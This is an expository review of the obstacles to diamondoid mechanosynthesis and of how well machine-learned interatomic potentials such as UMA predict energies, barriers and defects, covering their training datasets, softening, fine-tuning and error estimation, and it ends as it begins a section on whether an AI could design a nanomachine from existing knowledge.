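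Freitas and Merkle list many unsolved problems in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, and call the list "almost certainly incomplete". Some of the problems are calculations, such as working out whether small diamond parts would keep their shape and finding the minimum set of tools for building simple diamond structures. Others need equipment, such as a positioning system that can travel a micrometre and return to within 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres of its starting point, and a way to inspect a new tool without ruining it.

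CBN's researchers have since achieved several of the early goals on the list, but on silicon instead of diamond. Nobody has reported reaching the later ones, such as building a curved, strained shell.

Making the first tool is a separate problem, because there is no earlier tool to make it with. A patent from Zyvex Labs, a nanotechnology company, describes a possible method. Chemists would make the tip molecule in bulk, attach it upside down to a surface, grow a diamond handle around it from hot gas, and break the handle off. Exact energies would help predict whether the tip could survive this treatment. But a designer would also need to know how often the molecules attach in the intended orientation, where the diamond starts to grow, and where the handle breaks. CBN's inverted microscope avoids the need for a handle.

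### Stiff, clean and cold

A designer could reply that choosing conditions in which atoms can do very little removes the need to predict everything they might do. Stiff structures, a clean vacuum and low temperature all help to restrict them.

A tool held more stiffly is less likely to reach the wrong atoms. On hydrogen-covered diamond, neighbouring hydrogen atoms are about 0.25 nanometres apart. At room temperature, a tool held with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre is about 15% as likely to be halfway to the neighbouring atom as directly over its target. At 10 newtons per metre, the figure falls to about six in a billion. A designer can then leave many groups of atoms out of the search for side reactions, although attraction from the neighbouring atom could still pull the tool off course.

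Cooling makes many more unwanted reactions too slow to matter. For one weak point to have a 99% chance of lasting a day, the energy barrier must be at least about 1.18 electronvolts at room temperature, but only 0.30 at 77 kelvin. At 77 kelvin, a designer could therefore ignore most reactions with barriers above 0.30 electronvolts and would have much less need to simulate long periods. This does not apply while a tool is pressing on the workpiece.

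A vacuum limits contamination, but ordinary laboratory vacuums may not be good enough. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that at a pressure of 10⁻⁹ torr, about a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, a stray molecule would spoil an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds on average. The pressure would have to be about 10⁻¹³ torr for one site to have a 99% chance of staying clean for a day. Very cold walls help by trapping most gases.

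Freitas and Merkle also suggest working inside a tiny sealed box. At 10⁻⁹ torr and room temperature, a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres would contain about a third of a gas molecule on average. But its walls would have tens of billions of surface atoms, and a single molecule escaping from the walls could spoil the work.

CBN's carbon experiments already combine a caged tool molecule, a vacuum, a temperature of 4 kelvin and a surface capped with hydrogen. The high yields support the designer's reply. But 11 of the 351 trials ended in ways that nobody could explain. At that rate, a part built in 1,000 steps would have about 31 unexplained faults.

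These precautions help less with defects in the starting structure. Cold stops most defects from spreading, but it also stops them from healing, and someone still has to find them. Generous safety margins could allow for some of the remaining defects. The precautions help least with making the first tools, which have to be made by ordinary chemistry, often in warm liquids or hot gases where many reactions compete.

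## Machine-learned interatomic potentials and the data they are trained on

Searching for side reactions around a tool, or simulating a bearing through one full turn, requires calculating energies and forces far faster than quantum chemistry can. An interatomic potential calculates both from the positions of the atoms, without solving for the electrons. Scientists have used hand-written formulas for this for more than 60 years, usually fitting each one to a single material or family of molecules. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) dates the first machine-learned versions to almost two decades ago. The latest are universal potentials, single models that cover most of the periodic table.

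### From positions to forces

UMA, a family of universal potentials from Meta, works in much the same way as most of its rivals. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, describe the procedure:

1. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that depends on its element.
2. The program finds every pair of atoms less than 0.6 nanometres apart and encodes the distance and direction between them. An atom deep inside diamond has about 160 neighbours within this range.
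3. The network computes a "message" from each neighbour to each atom and uses the messages to update the atom's numbers. It repeats this several times, so information also arrives from the neighbours' neighbours.
4. A small network converts each atom's final numbers into an energy, and the program adds these energies together.
5. The program calculates the force on each atom from the slope of this total energy.

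In symbols, the total energy is

E = Σᵢ ε(surroundings of atom i).

Adamantane has only four kinds of atom: carbon with one hydrogen attached, carbon with two, and the hydrogens on each kind of carbon. The network therefore computes the molecule's energy by adding up four atomic energies, counted 4, 6, 4 and 12 times respectively. DFT provides only the total, so the network can divide it among the atoms in any way that fits the data.

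Each round of messages extends the model's reach. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) reports that the small version of UMA has four rounds. An atom's energy can therefore depend on atoms up to 2.4 nanometres away if there are atoms in between to link them. The bearing from *Nanosystems* is smaller than that, at 2.2 nanometres across. The reach is much shorter across an empty gap. Wood and colleagues warn that UMA models no interaction between a molecule and a surface 0.7 nanometres apart.

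Some models skip the last step and predict the forces directly, which is faster. But these forces may not be the slope of any energy, so a simulated shaft could gain energy on every turn even though nothing supplies it. Wood and colleagues use direct forces only in the first stage of training their small and medium models, then calculate forces from the slope of the energy in the second.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, to reduce a measure of total error called the loss. A common form is

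loss = w_E Σ (E − E_DFT)² + w_F Σ |F − F_DFT|².

The first sum runs over the training structures and the second over all the atoms in them. The weights w_E and w_F set the balance between energies and forces. Most of the training values are force components. A DFT calculation on the 206-atom bearing, for example, would give one energy and 618 force components. Because the errors are squared, an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so a few bad calculations can distort the fit. Many developers therefore use a loss that grows only linearly when errors are large.

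### Speed compared with DFT

The computing time for DFT with a simple functional grows as N³, where N is the number of atoms. A potential like UMA takes time roughly proportional to N, because each atom has a limited number of neighbours. Wood and colleagues say this reduces the time per calculation from "hours to less than a second".

Their March 2026 figures are for UMA-S-1.2, an updated small model, running on a single graphics processor. It computes 53 steps a second for 100 atoms, 24 a second for 1,000 atoms and about one every ten seconds for 100,000 atoms. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 atoms therefore slows the model by a factor of roughly 240, whereas the N³ rule implies a factor of a million for DFT.

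At these speeds, simulating a 200-picosecond turn of Ware's bearing in one-femtosecond steps would take 1 to 2.5 hours. Simulating a full day of motion would still be far from feasible. A simulation of diamond would probably run more slowly, because its atoms have more neighbours than the 50 or so per atom in the test systems.

Simpler models are much faster. Lysogorskiy and colleagues timed several of their own models on 128,000 tungsten atoms. The most accurate took 714 milliseconds per step, while the fastest took about 4 milliseconds but had roughly three times the error.

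### The main training sets

The first widely used universal potentials were trained mostly on MPtrj, a set of about 1.6 million structures that Bowen Deng and colleagues released in 2023. The structures come from the Materials Project, an open database of computed crystals, and are steps in DFT calculations that moved atoms towards their resting positions. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, point out that MPtrj contains only solid crystals. Nearly all the structures are also close to an energy minimum, so a model learns little from them about the higher parts of the energy landscape.

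*Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built at Meta. The team took known and hypothetical crystals, displaced their atoms at random or let them move in short simulations, and ran density functional theory (DFT) calculations on the results. Most of the structures have fewer than 20 atoms in a unit cell that repeats endlessly in all directions.

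*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent dataset for molecules. The dataset includes pieces of proteins, metal compounds, battery liquids and reacting organic molecules, averaging 50 atoms each. The calculations took 6.6 billion processor-core hours, or a little under 50 per calculation on average. At commercial prices, each calculation might cost a dollar or two, compared with the $100,000 that RCSB PDB assumes for a protein structure. *The Open Polymers 2026 (OPoly26) Dataset and Evaluations* (2025) adds pieces of polymers, calculated with the same settings.

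| Set | Contents | Calculations | DFT functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPtrj | Inorganic crystals, mostly near rest | about 1.6 million | PBE, PBE+U |
| OMat24 | Inorganic crystals, many far from rest | 118 million | PBE, PBE+U |
| OMol25 | Molecules and clusters of up to 350 atoms, 83 elements | over 140 million | ωB97M-V |
| OPoly26 | Pieces of polymers | over 6.35 million | ωB97M-V |

PBE is one of the simpler functionals, and PBE+U adds a correction for some metal compounds. The hybrid ωB97M-V is usually much more accurate for reaction barriers.

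UMA is trained on OMat24, OMol25 and three other sets, which cover molecules on catalyst surfaces (OC20), gases in porous frameworks (ODAC25) and molecular crystals (OMC25). Together, the five sets contain nearly 500 million structures. Because they use different DFT settings, the user has to specify which set's settings UMA's predictions should match.

In October 2026, Chorna, Malosso and colleagues published the largest collection so far in *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling*. They merged more than a thousand public sources into 1.7 billion structures, removed the energies and forces because the sources had calculated them in too many different ways, and then picked out the 16.8 million most diverse structures.

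The 1.7 billion structures are less varied than their number suggests. Half of them cluster around 117 of the 16.8 million in the diverse selection, and 115 million resemble one organic molecule of 26 atoms. Bulk solids make up 94% of the diverse selection, molecules about 3.5%, and the catalysis sets about 1%, partly because the solids combine so many elements. A designer working with carbon, hydrogen, silicon and germanium would need little of that variety and would care more about unusual arrangements of a few elements.

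Careful selection can also make up for a smaller dataset. Creed and colleagues cite models trained on 400,000 well-chosen structures that matched or beat others trained on OMat24, which is 250 times larger. They suspect that inconsistent settings and numerical noise in the large datasets partly explain this.

### The leading models of 2026

Developers compare universal potentials on a public leaderboard, Matbench Discovery. Half of the combined score depends on identifying stable crystals, 40% on predicting how well crystals conduct heat, and 10% on finding the atoms' resting positions. Lysogorskiy and colleagues found 62 fully scored models on it on 15 November 2026. The leaders included DPA-4.1, versions of TACE, and EquiformerV3, all with at least seven rounds of messages. Three models with only three or five rounds scored within 2% of the best. The gap between the best score and a perfect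 one had been halving about every year and a half.

Progress on this leaderboard is weak evidence about mechanosynthesis, because all the tests use bulk inorganic crystals. The reference values for stability also come from DFT, with the Materials Project's settings. Developers who train on OMat24 usually retrain their models briefly on data with those settings before submitting them. Barroso-Luque and colleagues calculated the formation energies of 423 compounds with both sets of settings, and the results differed by an average of 13.5 millielectronvolts per atom. UMA's errors on the stability test are only slightly larger, at 18 to 20 millielectronvolts per atom.

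### Calculations instead of measurements

The energies and forces in OMat24 and OMol25 were all calculated, whereas each entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) reports an experiment. Levine and colleagues took many of OMol25's protein fragments from PDB structures, but used this experimental information only as a starting point for the positions of the atoms.

The error of a trained potential therefore has two parts:

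E_model − E_true = (E_model − E_DFT) + (E_DFT − E_true).

The error of a machine-learned potential has two parts, its deviation from the DFT calculations it was trained on and the error of DFT itself. Training reduces the first part, and most published tests measure only that part. More data of the same kind can average out random noise in the calculations, but if the PBE functional makes a barrier too low, a potential that reproduces PBE perfectly will make it too low by the same amount.

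Some of these inherited errors come from choices unrelated to the functional. For OMat24, Barroso-Luque and colleagues started the calculation for every magnetic crystal with its atomic magnets pointing the same way. In some crystals, the magnets alternate in the lowest-energy state, so a model trained on OMat24 will tend to give the energy of the wrong state. This hardly matters for diamond.

The two parts can also add up. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with the measured energies needed to break molecules into separate atoms. Ordinary PBE calculations had a typical error of 0.18 electronvolts per atom. A universal potential trained on PBE data had an error of 0.37, probably higher because its training set consisted mostly of slightly distorted solids and had few isolated atoms or broken molecules. The potential and PBE were equally accurate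 for the spacing of atoms in crystals.

### Calibration on experiments

Kellner and colleagues then used measurements to correct the models. They trained five universal potentials, each on a different version of DFT, and combined them:

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + w₄E₄ + w₅E₅, where the weights add up to 1.

The weights were fitted to measured properties of 222 molecules and 44 solids. The fit used the energy needed to separate the atoms in each molecule and solid, as well as each solid's crystal spacing and resistance to compression. This gives at most 354 measurements, and some outliers were dropped. The fit also produces a range of other plausible weights. If these give different predictions for a new material, the prediction gets a wide error bar.

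The researchers tested the result on 21 liquids, including water, molten silicon and molten germanium. The typical error in density was 0.44 grams per cubic centimetre, the same as for the best of the five potentials on its own. However, calibration did provide realistic error bars, which were generally wider where the predictions were worse. With some shortcuts, these error bars added almost nothing to the computing time.

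Such warnings could be useful to a designer, but they miss errors that all five potentials share. Because the weights add up to 1, a shared error passes unchanged into the combined prediction, and it does not widen the error bar because the alternatives all agree. None of the five DFT versions is a hybrid, so they share much of the error that comes from an electron repelling itself, which can distort the energy of a stretched bond. The calibration data include no reaction barriers, which might have exposed the problem. For breaking molecules into atoms, the calibrated potential had a typical error of 0.29 electronvolts per atom, which is better than any of the five alone but worse than an ordinary PBE calculation.

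### Tools, radicals and stretched bonds

OMol25 covers isolated radicals fairly well. It includes structures with up to ten unpaired electrons, and one of its sources is a database of radical reactions. Levine and colleagues also attached random organic groups to silicon and germanium atoms. CBN's germanium tool has 49 atoms, close to the average for the dataset, so a model trained on OMol25 has probably learned from many molecules like it.

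OMol25 also includes bonds under tension. To generate some of its reactions, the researchers applied an artificial force that pushed apart the atoms in one bond and pushed together the atoms that would form another. They increased the force until the reaction happened, then ran DFT on snapshots taken along the way. They also allowed the two electrons of a breaking bond to settle on different atoms, which avoids the worst of the problem with stretched H₂. This procedure is close to mechanosynthesis, except that these molecules could bend and turn freely, while a tool on a stiff support and an atom in a crystal cannot.

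Solids under tension are much rarer. Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026), in *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, note that surfaces and highly strained structures are under-represented in the widely used datasets. To simulate two zirconia grains pulling apart until the neck between them thinned to a wire, they had to calculate their own training structures.

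The biggest gap is probably in structures that contain both the tool and the workpiece. OMat24 has no surfaces and no missing atoms, so it can't include a hydrogen-covered face with two hydrogens removed. OMol25 has no extended solids. OC20 has molecules on surfaces, but they were chosen for catalysis. A few of the 1.7 billion structures may be suitable, and a designer could check using a program from Chorna and colleagues that shows whether a new structure resembles those in the collection. But they point out that merging datasets cannot add kinds of structure that none of the datasets sampled.

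The gap might not matter much, because the models calculate energy as a sum of atomic contributions and so could learn about the tool from molecules and about the workpiece from solids. Creed and colleagues make a similar argument about crystals and glasses, which share many local arrangements. The argument also partly addresses an objection from Wong and Yang, who compare OMol25's 83 million different molecules with the 166 billion possible organic molecules of up to 17 atoms.

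The polymer data suggest that this argument has limits. Adding OPoly26 "dramatically" improved predictions for reactions inside dense polymers, even though OMol25 already contained many reactions. The crowded surroundings evidently made a difference, and a tool pressed against a surface also has crowded surroundings.

A tool above a diamond surface is part molecule and part solid, so UMA's user must also choose between two datasets' settings. OMol25's are more accurate, but the dataset has no extended surfaces. The alternative is a dataset that describes solids with a simpler functional. UMA's only input about spin is the total for the structure. In CBN's carbon step, the tool brings one unpaired electron to a gap with two, and the network has to infer where all three are. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of input may not be enough to describe how spin is distributed.

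More calculations could fill many of these gaps without new experiments. In *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning*, Hänseroth, Flötotto and Dreßler (2026) found that about 2,000 new DFT calculations were often enough to adapt a universal potential to a particular material. A designer could cut out the end of the tool and a patch of the surface, cap the cut edges with hydrogen, and treat the cluster as one molecule. At OMol25's average time per calculation, 2,000 such calculations would take around 90,000 core hours, although clusters much larger than 50 atoms would take longer.

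## How these potentials behave outside their training data

A designer who skips those extra calculations has to use a universal potential on structures its training data may not cover. A structure is in distribution if it resembles the training examples, and out of distribution otherwise. The resemblance depends mostly on each atom's surroundings, because the potential adds up a contribution from each atom based on what is around it. A new molecule made of common chemical groups may therefore be in distribution, while a common crystal with one half-broken bond may not be.

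### What an average error can hide

A structure can differ from the training data in its elements, geometry, energy or bonding. Developers usually report an average error over many test structures, and a low average can hide failures on structures that differ in any of these ways.

Good results for some elements can outweigh bad results for others. *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT* (Shuang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on metals and alloys, including the boundaries between crystal grains in 56 metals. CHGNet, an early universal potential, had energy errors below 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom for metals in the first three groups of the periodic table, but 10 to 37 meV for transition metals in groups 4 to 11.

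The test set may contain nothing like a new geometry. In the same study, the best models had errors of at most 5 meV per atom on defects inside solid tungsten. On small tungsten clusters with exposed surfaces, errors ranged from 18.6 meV to 869 meV.

High-energy structures are rare in most test sets, so errors on them have little effect on the average. The usual measure, error per atom, makes these errors look even smaller. An error of 0.3 electronvolts at one reacting site in the 206-atom bearing comes to only 1.5 meV per atom, which would be an excellent score on any benchmark.

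An average error can also hide large errors on structures with unusual bonding. Suppose that 1% of the test structures contain a broken bond, and that a potential is wrong by 200 meV per atom on those and by 5 meV per atom on the rest. Its average error is about 7 meV per atom, which is too low to reveal the problem with broken bonds.

A potential's average error can leave out calculations that failed. In *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?*, Guo, Gui and Wang (2026) calculated 44 barriers for lithium and sodium ions moving through crystals. Eight of the calculations with M3GNet, another early potential, broke down or gave an impossible barrier, and the researchers had to leave these out of its average error. For this reason, Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) recommend in *MatCalc* that the failure rate be treated as a separate measure of a model's quality.

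### Softening in the early models

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that three early potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, systematically gave energies and forces that were too low for surfaces, for missing or misplaced atoms, and for ions moving between sites. All three had been trained on Materials Project crystals whose atoms were close to their resting positions. More than 90% of 229 materials vibrated too slowly in the models. For 470 routes that magnesium ions could take through crystals, the average error in the energy barrier was 0.30 electronvolts for MACE-MP-0 and 0.49 for M3GNet, and most of the barriers were too low.

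The researchers call this effect softening. Near the bottom of a valley in the potential energy surface, the energy rises roughly as

E ≈ ½kx²,

where x is the distance from the bottom and k is the curvature. Training structures near the bottom have small energies and small forces, so a model can fit them well and still learn a value of k that is somewhat too low. The error in the energy then grows with distance, and the passes between valleys come out too low.

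To measure softening, Deng and colleagues plotted the predicted forces against DFT forces for structures shaken at high temperature. A slope of 1 would mean no softening. CHGNet's slope for one lithium compound was 0.859. If the same factor applied to a barrier of 1 electronvolt, the model would predict 0.86 electronvolts, and the predicted rate at room temperature would be about 230 times too fast.

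Softening has a consistent direction, so multiplying every energy by a constant removes much of it. A single DFT calculation is enough to find the constant. This correction raised CHGNet's slope to 0.965 but reduced its average force error only from 0.30 to 0.27 nanonewtons, so most of the error did not come from the slope. Retraining the whole model on ten structures reduced the error to 0.20 nanonewtons.

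A softened potential underestimates the force needed for every structural change. A designer who trusted one would reject some bearings that would have lasted and approve some positional reactions that need more force than the simulation predicts.

### The case for the newer models

Researchers have since added many structures far from equilibrium to the training sets, and this has clearly helped. *MP-ALOE* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 crystals in which every atom was displaced by 5% of the average distance between atoms. Two models trained on distorted structures seemed to have overcome the softening.

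Guo and colleagues found the same trend in barriers. A MACE model trained on MPtrj had an average error of 0.312 electronvolts. Adding crystals from the Alexandria database reduced the error to 0.148, and adding OMat24 reduced it to 0.089. Versions of Orb-v3, a newer potential, had errors of 0.075 to 0.111 electronvolts, about the same as the usual uncertainty in DFT. Guo and colleagues conclude that the best models are ready to screen battery materials without retraining.

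The results for defects in metals are even better. Shuang and colleagues collected 54,084 structures, many with missing atoms, grain boundaries or slipped layers. On most of the sets, the best versions of EquiformerV2 had energy errors of at most 5 meV per atom, lower than those of potentials made specially for the materials. Liu and colleagues found that newer universal potentials had errors for defects similar to those of potentials made for single elements.

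Shuang and colleagues' work on tungsten supports the optimists' main argument, that a model can apply what it learns from one material to another. Models trained on tungsten alone could not adequately describe its complex defects. The models that succeeded were trained on more than 100 million structures covering most of the periodic table. The same may be true for covalent materials, such as those that make up a tool and its workpiece.

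Metals are probably an easier case, though, because their electrons spread over many atoms, so an atom that loses a neighbour is not left with a dangling bond. Lithium and sodium ions also move between sites without breaking strong covalent bonds. Even so, none of the models in Guo's study could reliably rank materials by the activation energies calculated from simulations of moving ions.

### Tests on harder cases

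Hänseroth and colleagues tested nine untuned potentials on seven materials in which atoms react or move about, including phenol in water, a lithium–silicon compound and several acids that conduct protons. None was accurate enough across all seven.

The most difficult case was a sheet of molybdenum disulfide with some sulfur atoms missing. A neighbouring sulfur atom can jump into the gap, and DFT gives a barrier of about 0.8 electronvolts. The best untuned potential, PET-OAM-XL, put the barrier about 0.3 electronvolts too low. At 300 kelvin this changes the rate by a factor of

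exp(0.3 / 0.0259) ≈ 110,000.

The rough rule for reaction rates gives one jump about every three seconds with the DFT barrier, but one every 25 microseconds with the potential's barrier.

The same error would matter less for a reaction that a tool drives by pushing. If the barrier falls as steeply as in CBN's hydrogen removal, 0.3 electronvolts corresponds to about 0.025 nanometres of tool movement, half the researchers' step size. The error would matter much more for unwanted reactions that happen spontaneously, such as damage to a bearing or to a tool waiting for use.

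#### Missing carbon atoms

Coronene is a flat molecule with 24 carbon atoms, a fragment of graphene edged with hydrogen. In *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential* (2026), Tuzhykov, Soloviev and colleagues removed one or two of its carbon atoms, or only rotated a bond. They compared the energy each change required in DFT with the energy predicted by a version of the SevenNet potential trained on 250 million structures from 15 datasets.

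| Defect | C–H bonds broken | DFT (eV) | SevenNet (eV) | Difference (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated bond | 0 | 1.89 | 1.88 | −0.01 |
| One atom missing | 0 | 1.81 | 1.51 | −0.30 |
| One atom missing | 1 | 2.50 | 1.76 | −0.74 |
| Two atoms missing | 0 | 1.14 | 0.49 | −0.65 |
| Two atoms missing | 1 | 4.59 | 3.74 | −0.86 |
| Two atoms missing | 2 | 5.80 | 4.69 | −1.11 |

SevenNet gave a lower energy than DFT in all 28 cases with missing atoms, but part of the difference probably comes from an error in the DFT values. Calculating the energy needed to remove an atom requires the energy of carbon in a graphene sheet, and the DFT value for this is 0.36 electronvolts per atom higher than SevenNet's. With the DFT values, making coronene from graphene and hydrogen would release about 7 electronvolts, but the measured heat of formation of coronene is positive. The DFT value for graphene therefore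 looks wrong, and correcting it would remove most of the difference for defects with no broken C–H bonds.

Comparing defects with the same number of missing carbon atoms avoids this problem. Breaking one C–H bond increases SevenNet's error by 0.44 electronvolts when one atom is missing, and breaking two increases it by 0.46 when two are missing. So the potential does seem to underestimate the energy needed to leave carbon with unused bonds, which mechanosynthesis tools rely on. It still ranked three ways of closing the same gap in the right order, but it underestimated the energy range between them by about 10%.

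#### Wires, sheets and crowded atoms

Zanineli and colleagues tested 26 potentials on zirconia in five shapes, from bulk crystal to wires one atom thick. After they corrected for differences in the energy scales, Orb-v3 did best, with an energy error of 6 meV per atom and a force error of about 0.32 nanonewtons. That force error is as large as the peak attraction Zhang and colleagues measured between a silicon tip and hydrogenated diamond. The force errors were largest in the thin necks and wires, even though the researchers had excluded any structure with a force above 4.8 nanonewtons on an atom.

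Classical potentials can still compete with universal ones for some materials. In *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative*, Maździarz (2026) compared the two on 19 forms of four sheet materials. For molybdenum disulfide, classical potentials, which are hand-written formulas, had total errors about 2% lower than the best universal potential. Universal potentials did better for germanium and tin. Orb-v3 gave the most accurate shapes for all four materials. Stiffness, which a designer would need to work out how far a part bends under load, was much harder to predict.

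*Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (Parackal, Armiento and Trybel, 2026) maps how a crystal's energy changes as its atoms are moved step by step in two directions, keeping its symmetry. One of the crystals, a tungsten nitride (W₂N₃), was not in any of the models' training data. All nine models found the resting position and the general curvature around it, but two of the older ones, SevenNet-0 and CHGNet, gave noisy or distorted energies where atoms came very close together. Some versions of MACE have an extra repulsion term for atoms at such short distances. A tool pressed too hard against its workpiece could bring atoms this close together, and a false dip in the energy there could look like a new reaction.

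### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing potential a little further on new calculations for the material of interest. The usual procedure is to run a simulation with the universal potential, pick some of the structures that appear, recalculate them with DFT and train on the results.

The choice of structures matters. Hänseroth and colleagues corrected the sulfur barrier with 2,000 structures from simulations with a newer version of MACE. Another 2,000 from simulations with the older MACE-MP-0 did not correct it, although both sets had DFT energies. The older potential's simulations had presumably not reached the arrangements near the top of the barrier, and correct energies for other arrangements could not make up for their absence.

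Fine-tuning in rounds needed fewer DFT calculations than using a single batch. The researchers trained on 200 structures, used the improved model to generate 200 more for training, and repeated this once. The third model reproduced the barrier after 600 calculations in total, whereas a model trained on a single batch of 600 did not. Softening helps when generating structures, because the simulation crosses the lowered barriers more often and collects more structures near the top. But when the researchers started from structures generated by PET-OAM-XL, extra rounds eventually made the model worse. Across all the materials, about two-thirds of the fine-tuned models based on newer potentials reached the target accuracy.

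Wong and Yang got a similar result with a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and dissolved metals. With up to 50 new structures, models trained on a single batch of structures from the untuned potential had energy errors of about 10 meV per atom, while most of those trained in rounds had errors of about 6 meV per atom. In simulations, the single-batch models also produced reactions that would not really happen. In a search for side reactions, someone would have to check each of these false positives with DFT.

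Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. When Zanineli and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one shape of zirconia, its errors for other shapes often rose. Training on a mixture of shapes reduced this problem. For mechanosynthesis, a sensible mixture would include the tool alone, the surface alone, and the two in contact at many distances and angles.

It remains difficult to know when a model has been tuned enough. Hänseroth and colleagues advise checking the tuned model against the quantity the user needs. For a barrier, that requires a DFT calculation of the same barrier or a very similar one. Checking a few reactions this way is reasonable if the designer then uses the potential for thousands of others, but it gives less assurance about a reaction unlike any of those checked.

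### Error bars and refusals

A potential with reliable error warnings would be useful even where its predictions were poor, because the designer could run DFT on the doubtful structures or choose a different reaction.

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tested three ways of estimating errors from the numbers that a MACE model computes for each structure. The simplest measures how far a structure's numbers are from those of the nearest training examples, and the other two use small additional networks. The researchers trained all three on large sets of crystals, then applied them to molecules attached to surfaces, which were outside the training data.

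A ranking score measured whether the predictions with the largest estimated errors were the worst. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The best score was 0.76, but on some of the seven test sets the score was negative, so predictions with lower estimated errors tended to be worse. With the better MACE model and more training data, each method of estimating error had a negative score on only one set. The remaining failures involved medium-sized organic molecules on surfaces, which are similar to a molecular machine's tool and workpiece. Further training on examples from the hardest sets made the scores positive.

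The size of the estimated errors was less reliable than their order. Some methods averaged more than 0.35 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. A designer could therefore use the estimates to decide which structures to recalculate first, but not to calculate the chance that a step will work.

Wong and Yang suggest a check that needs less computation. They summarise the atomic surroundings in the training structures as a few main patterns of variation, then measure how much of a new structure these patterns leave unexplained. A large remainder suggests that the potential is extrapolating. Consistent energies for equivalent atoms are a weaker sign of accuracy. In coronene, SevenNet's energies for equivalent atoms agreed to within 0.002 electronvolts, but its error in the energy needed to break bonds at the edge was far larger.

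Another option is to reject structures for which none of the available potentials can be trusted. In *Active rejection enables reliable generalization of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran several universal potentials on each structure and trained a classifier to decide which, if any, to trust. Strong disagreement between the potentials counts as a warning. They calibrated the classifier on about 18,000 new DFT calculations. With five potentials, it accepted 77% of structures, and 93% of the accepted predictions met the study's standard.

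The standard was loose, allowing an energy error of up to 0.1 electronvolts per atom, or almost 5 electronvolts for CBN's 49-atom tool. Much of this error would cancel when a designer compared two similar structures. A stricter limit is possible, but it would make the classifier reject more structures. The classifier was also calibrated mostly on small crystals, with a median of 11 atoms. Luo and colleagues wanted to produce training data, for which this accuracy may be adequate. A designer who applied the same method to positional reactions might find that it rejected most of the interesting ones.

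### Wider training sets

Training on more varied data reduced MACE's barrier errors by more than two-thirds in Guo's tests, so broadening the training set has the best record of any remedy so far. Simply adding more structures is less promising. The subtitle of *Atoms that Matter* (2026) describes the largest materials datasets as 99% redundant.

Combining data can also introduce errors. MPtrj, Alexandria and OMat24 mix PBE and PBE+U calculations. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on them mispredicted how strongly molecules containing oxygen bind to certain metals by 3 to 6 electronvolts. Models trained on MatPES, a smaller set that uses one functional throughout, did not make these errors.

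Models trained on calculations with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional than PBE for many solids, had median errors against experiment of at most 7% for eight properties of bulk materials, compared with up to 22% for models trained on PBE. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) recommends comparing a model's error with the disagreement between DFT databases, since a model can't meaningfully agree with DFT more closely than DFT calculations agree with each other.

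Fine-tuning, error estimates, rejection and wider training sets get their reference values from further computation, so they need no new measurements. The exception is calibration on experiments, which Kellner and colleagues attempted.

None of the computational remedies corrects errors in the reference method. For missing atoms in graphene, Tuzhykov and colleagues cite diffusion Monte Carlo calculations showing that standard DFT gave energies about 1 electronvolt too low. A potential that predicted even lower energies than DFT would add to that error. A designer could reduce both errors by training on a more accurate method, at least for clusters small enough to calculate that way.

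### A test for diamondoid tools

None of these tests includes a tool placing carbon on a hydrogen-covered surface. The coronene test is the closest, because coronene has hydrogen at its edges and some of its defects leave carbon atoms with unused bonds. But coronene's electrons spread across the whole flat molecule, unlike those in diamond.

A suitable test could start with four combinations: the germanium tool and its all-carbon version, each above hydrogen-covered silicon and hydrogen-covered diamond. For each combination, the testers would use DFT to calculate the energy and forces at 20 heights during the approach and 20 during the withdrawal, with the tool at each of six sideways positions. These 960 calculations would take upwards of 45,000 processor-core hours at OMol25's average time per calculation. The testers would have to keep these structures, and closely similar ones, out of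 the training data.

The test should score potentials on what a designer needs to know, such as the height at which the barrier disappears, the bond that breaks first on withdrawal, and the gap between the intended reaction and its nearest rival. It should report the worst error for each measure as well as the average, and count failed simulations as failures. Chemical accuracy, 0.043 electronvolts, would be a demanding but sensible target for the gap between rival reactions. The best average barrier error in Guo's study was 0.075 electronvolts.

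The DFT part would show only whether a potential matches DFT. A second part could test predictions of the outcomes of real trials. CBN's results already provide some good questions, such as why the germanium tool works better on a prepared site than on bare silicon. Those answers are now public, so a fair contest would need trials that the company or another laboratory had run but not yet published, just as CASP uses unpublished protein structures.

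## What an AI could work out without new experiments

Sceptics who doubt that an AI could design a working nanomachine from existing knowledge rely on an argument with four premises:

1. To design the machine, the AI must reliably predict how its parts and assembly steps will behave.
2. Reliable predictions need either relevant data or accurate theory.
3. The relevant data do not exist.
4. Quantum chemistry and learned models are too inaccurate to take their place.

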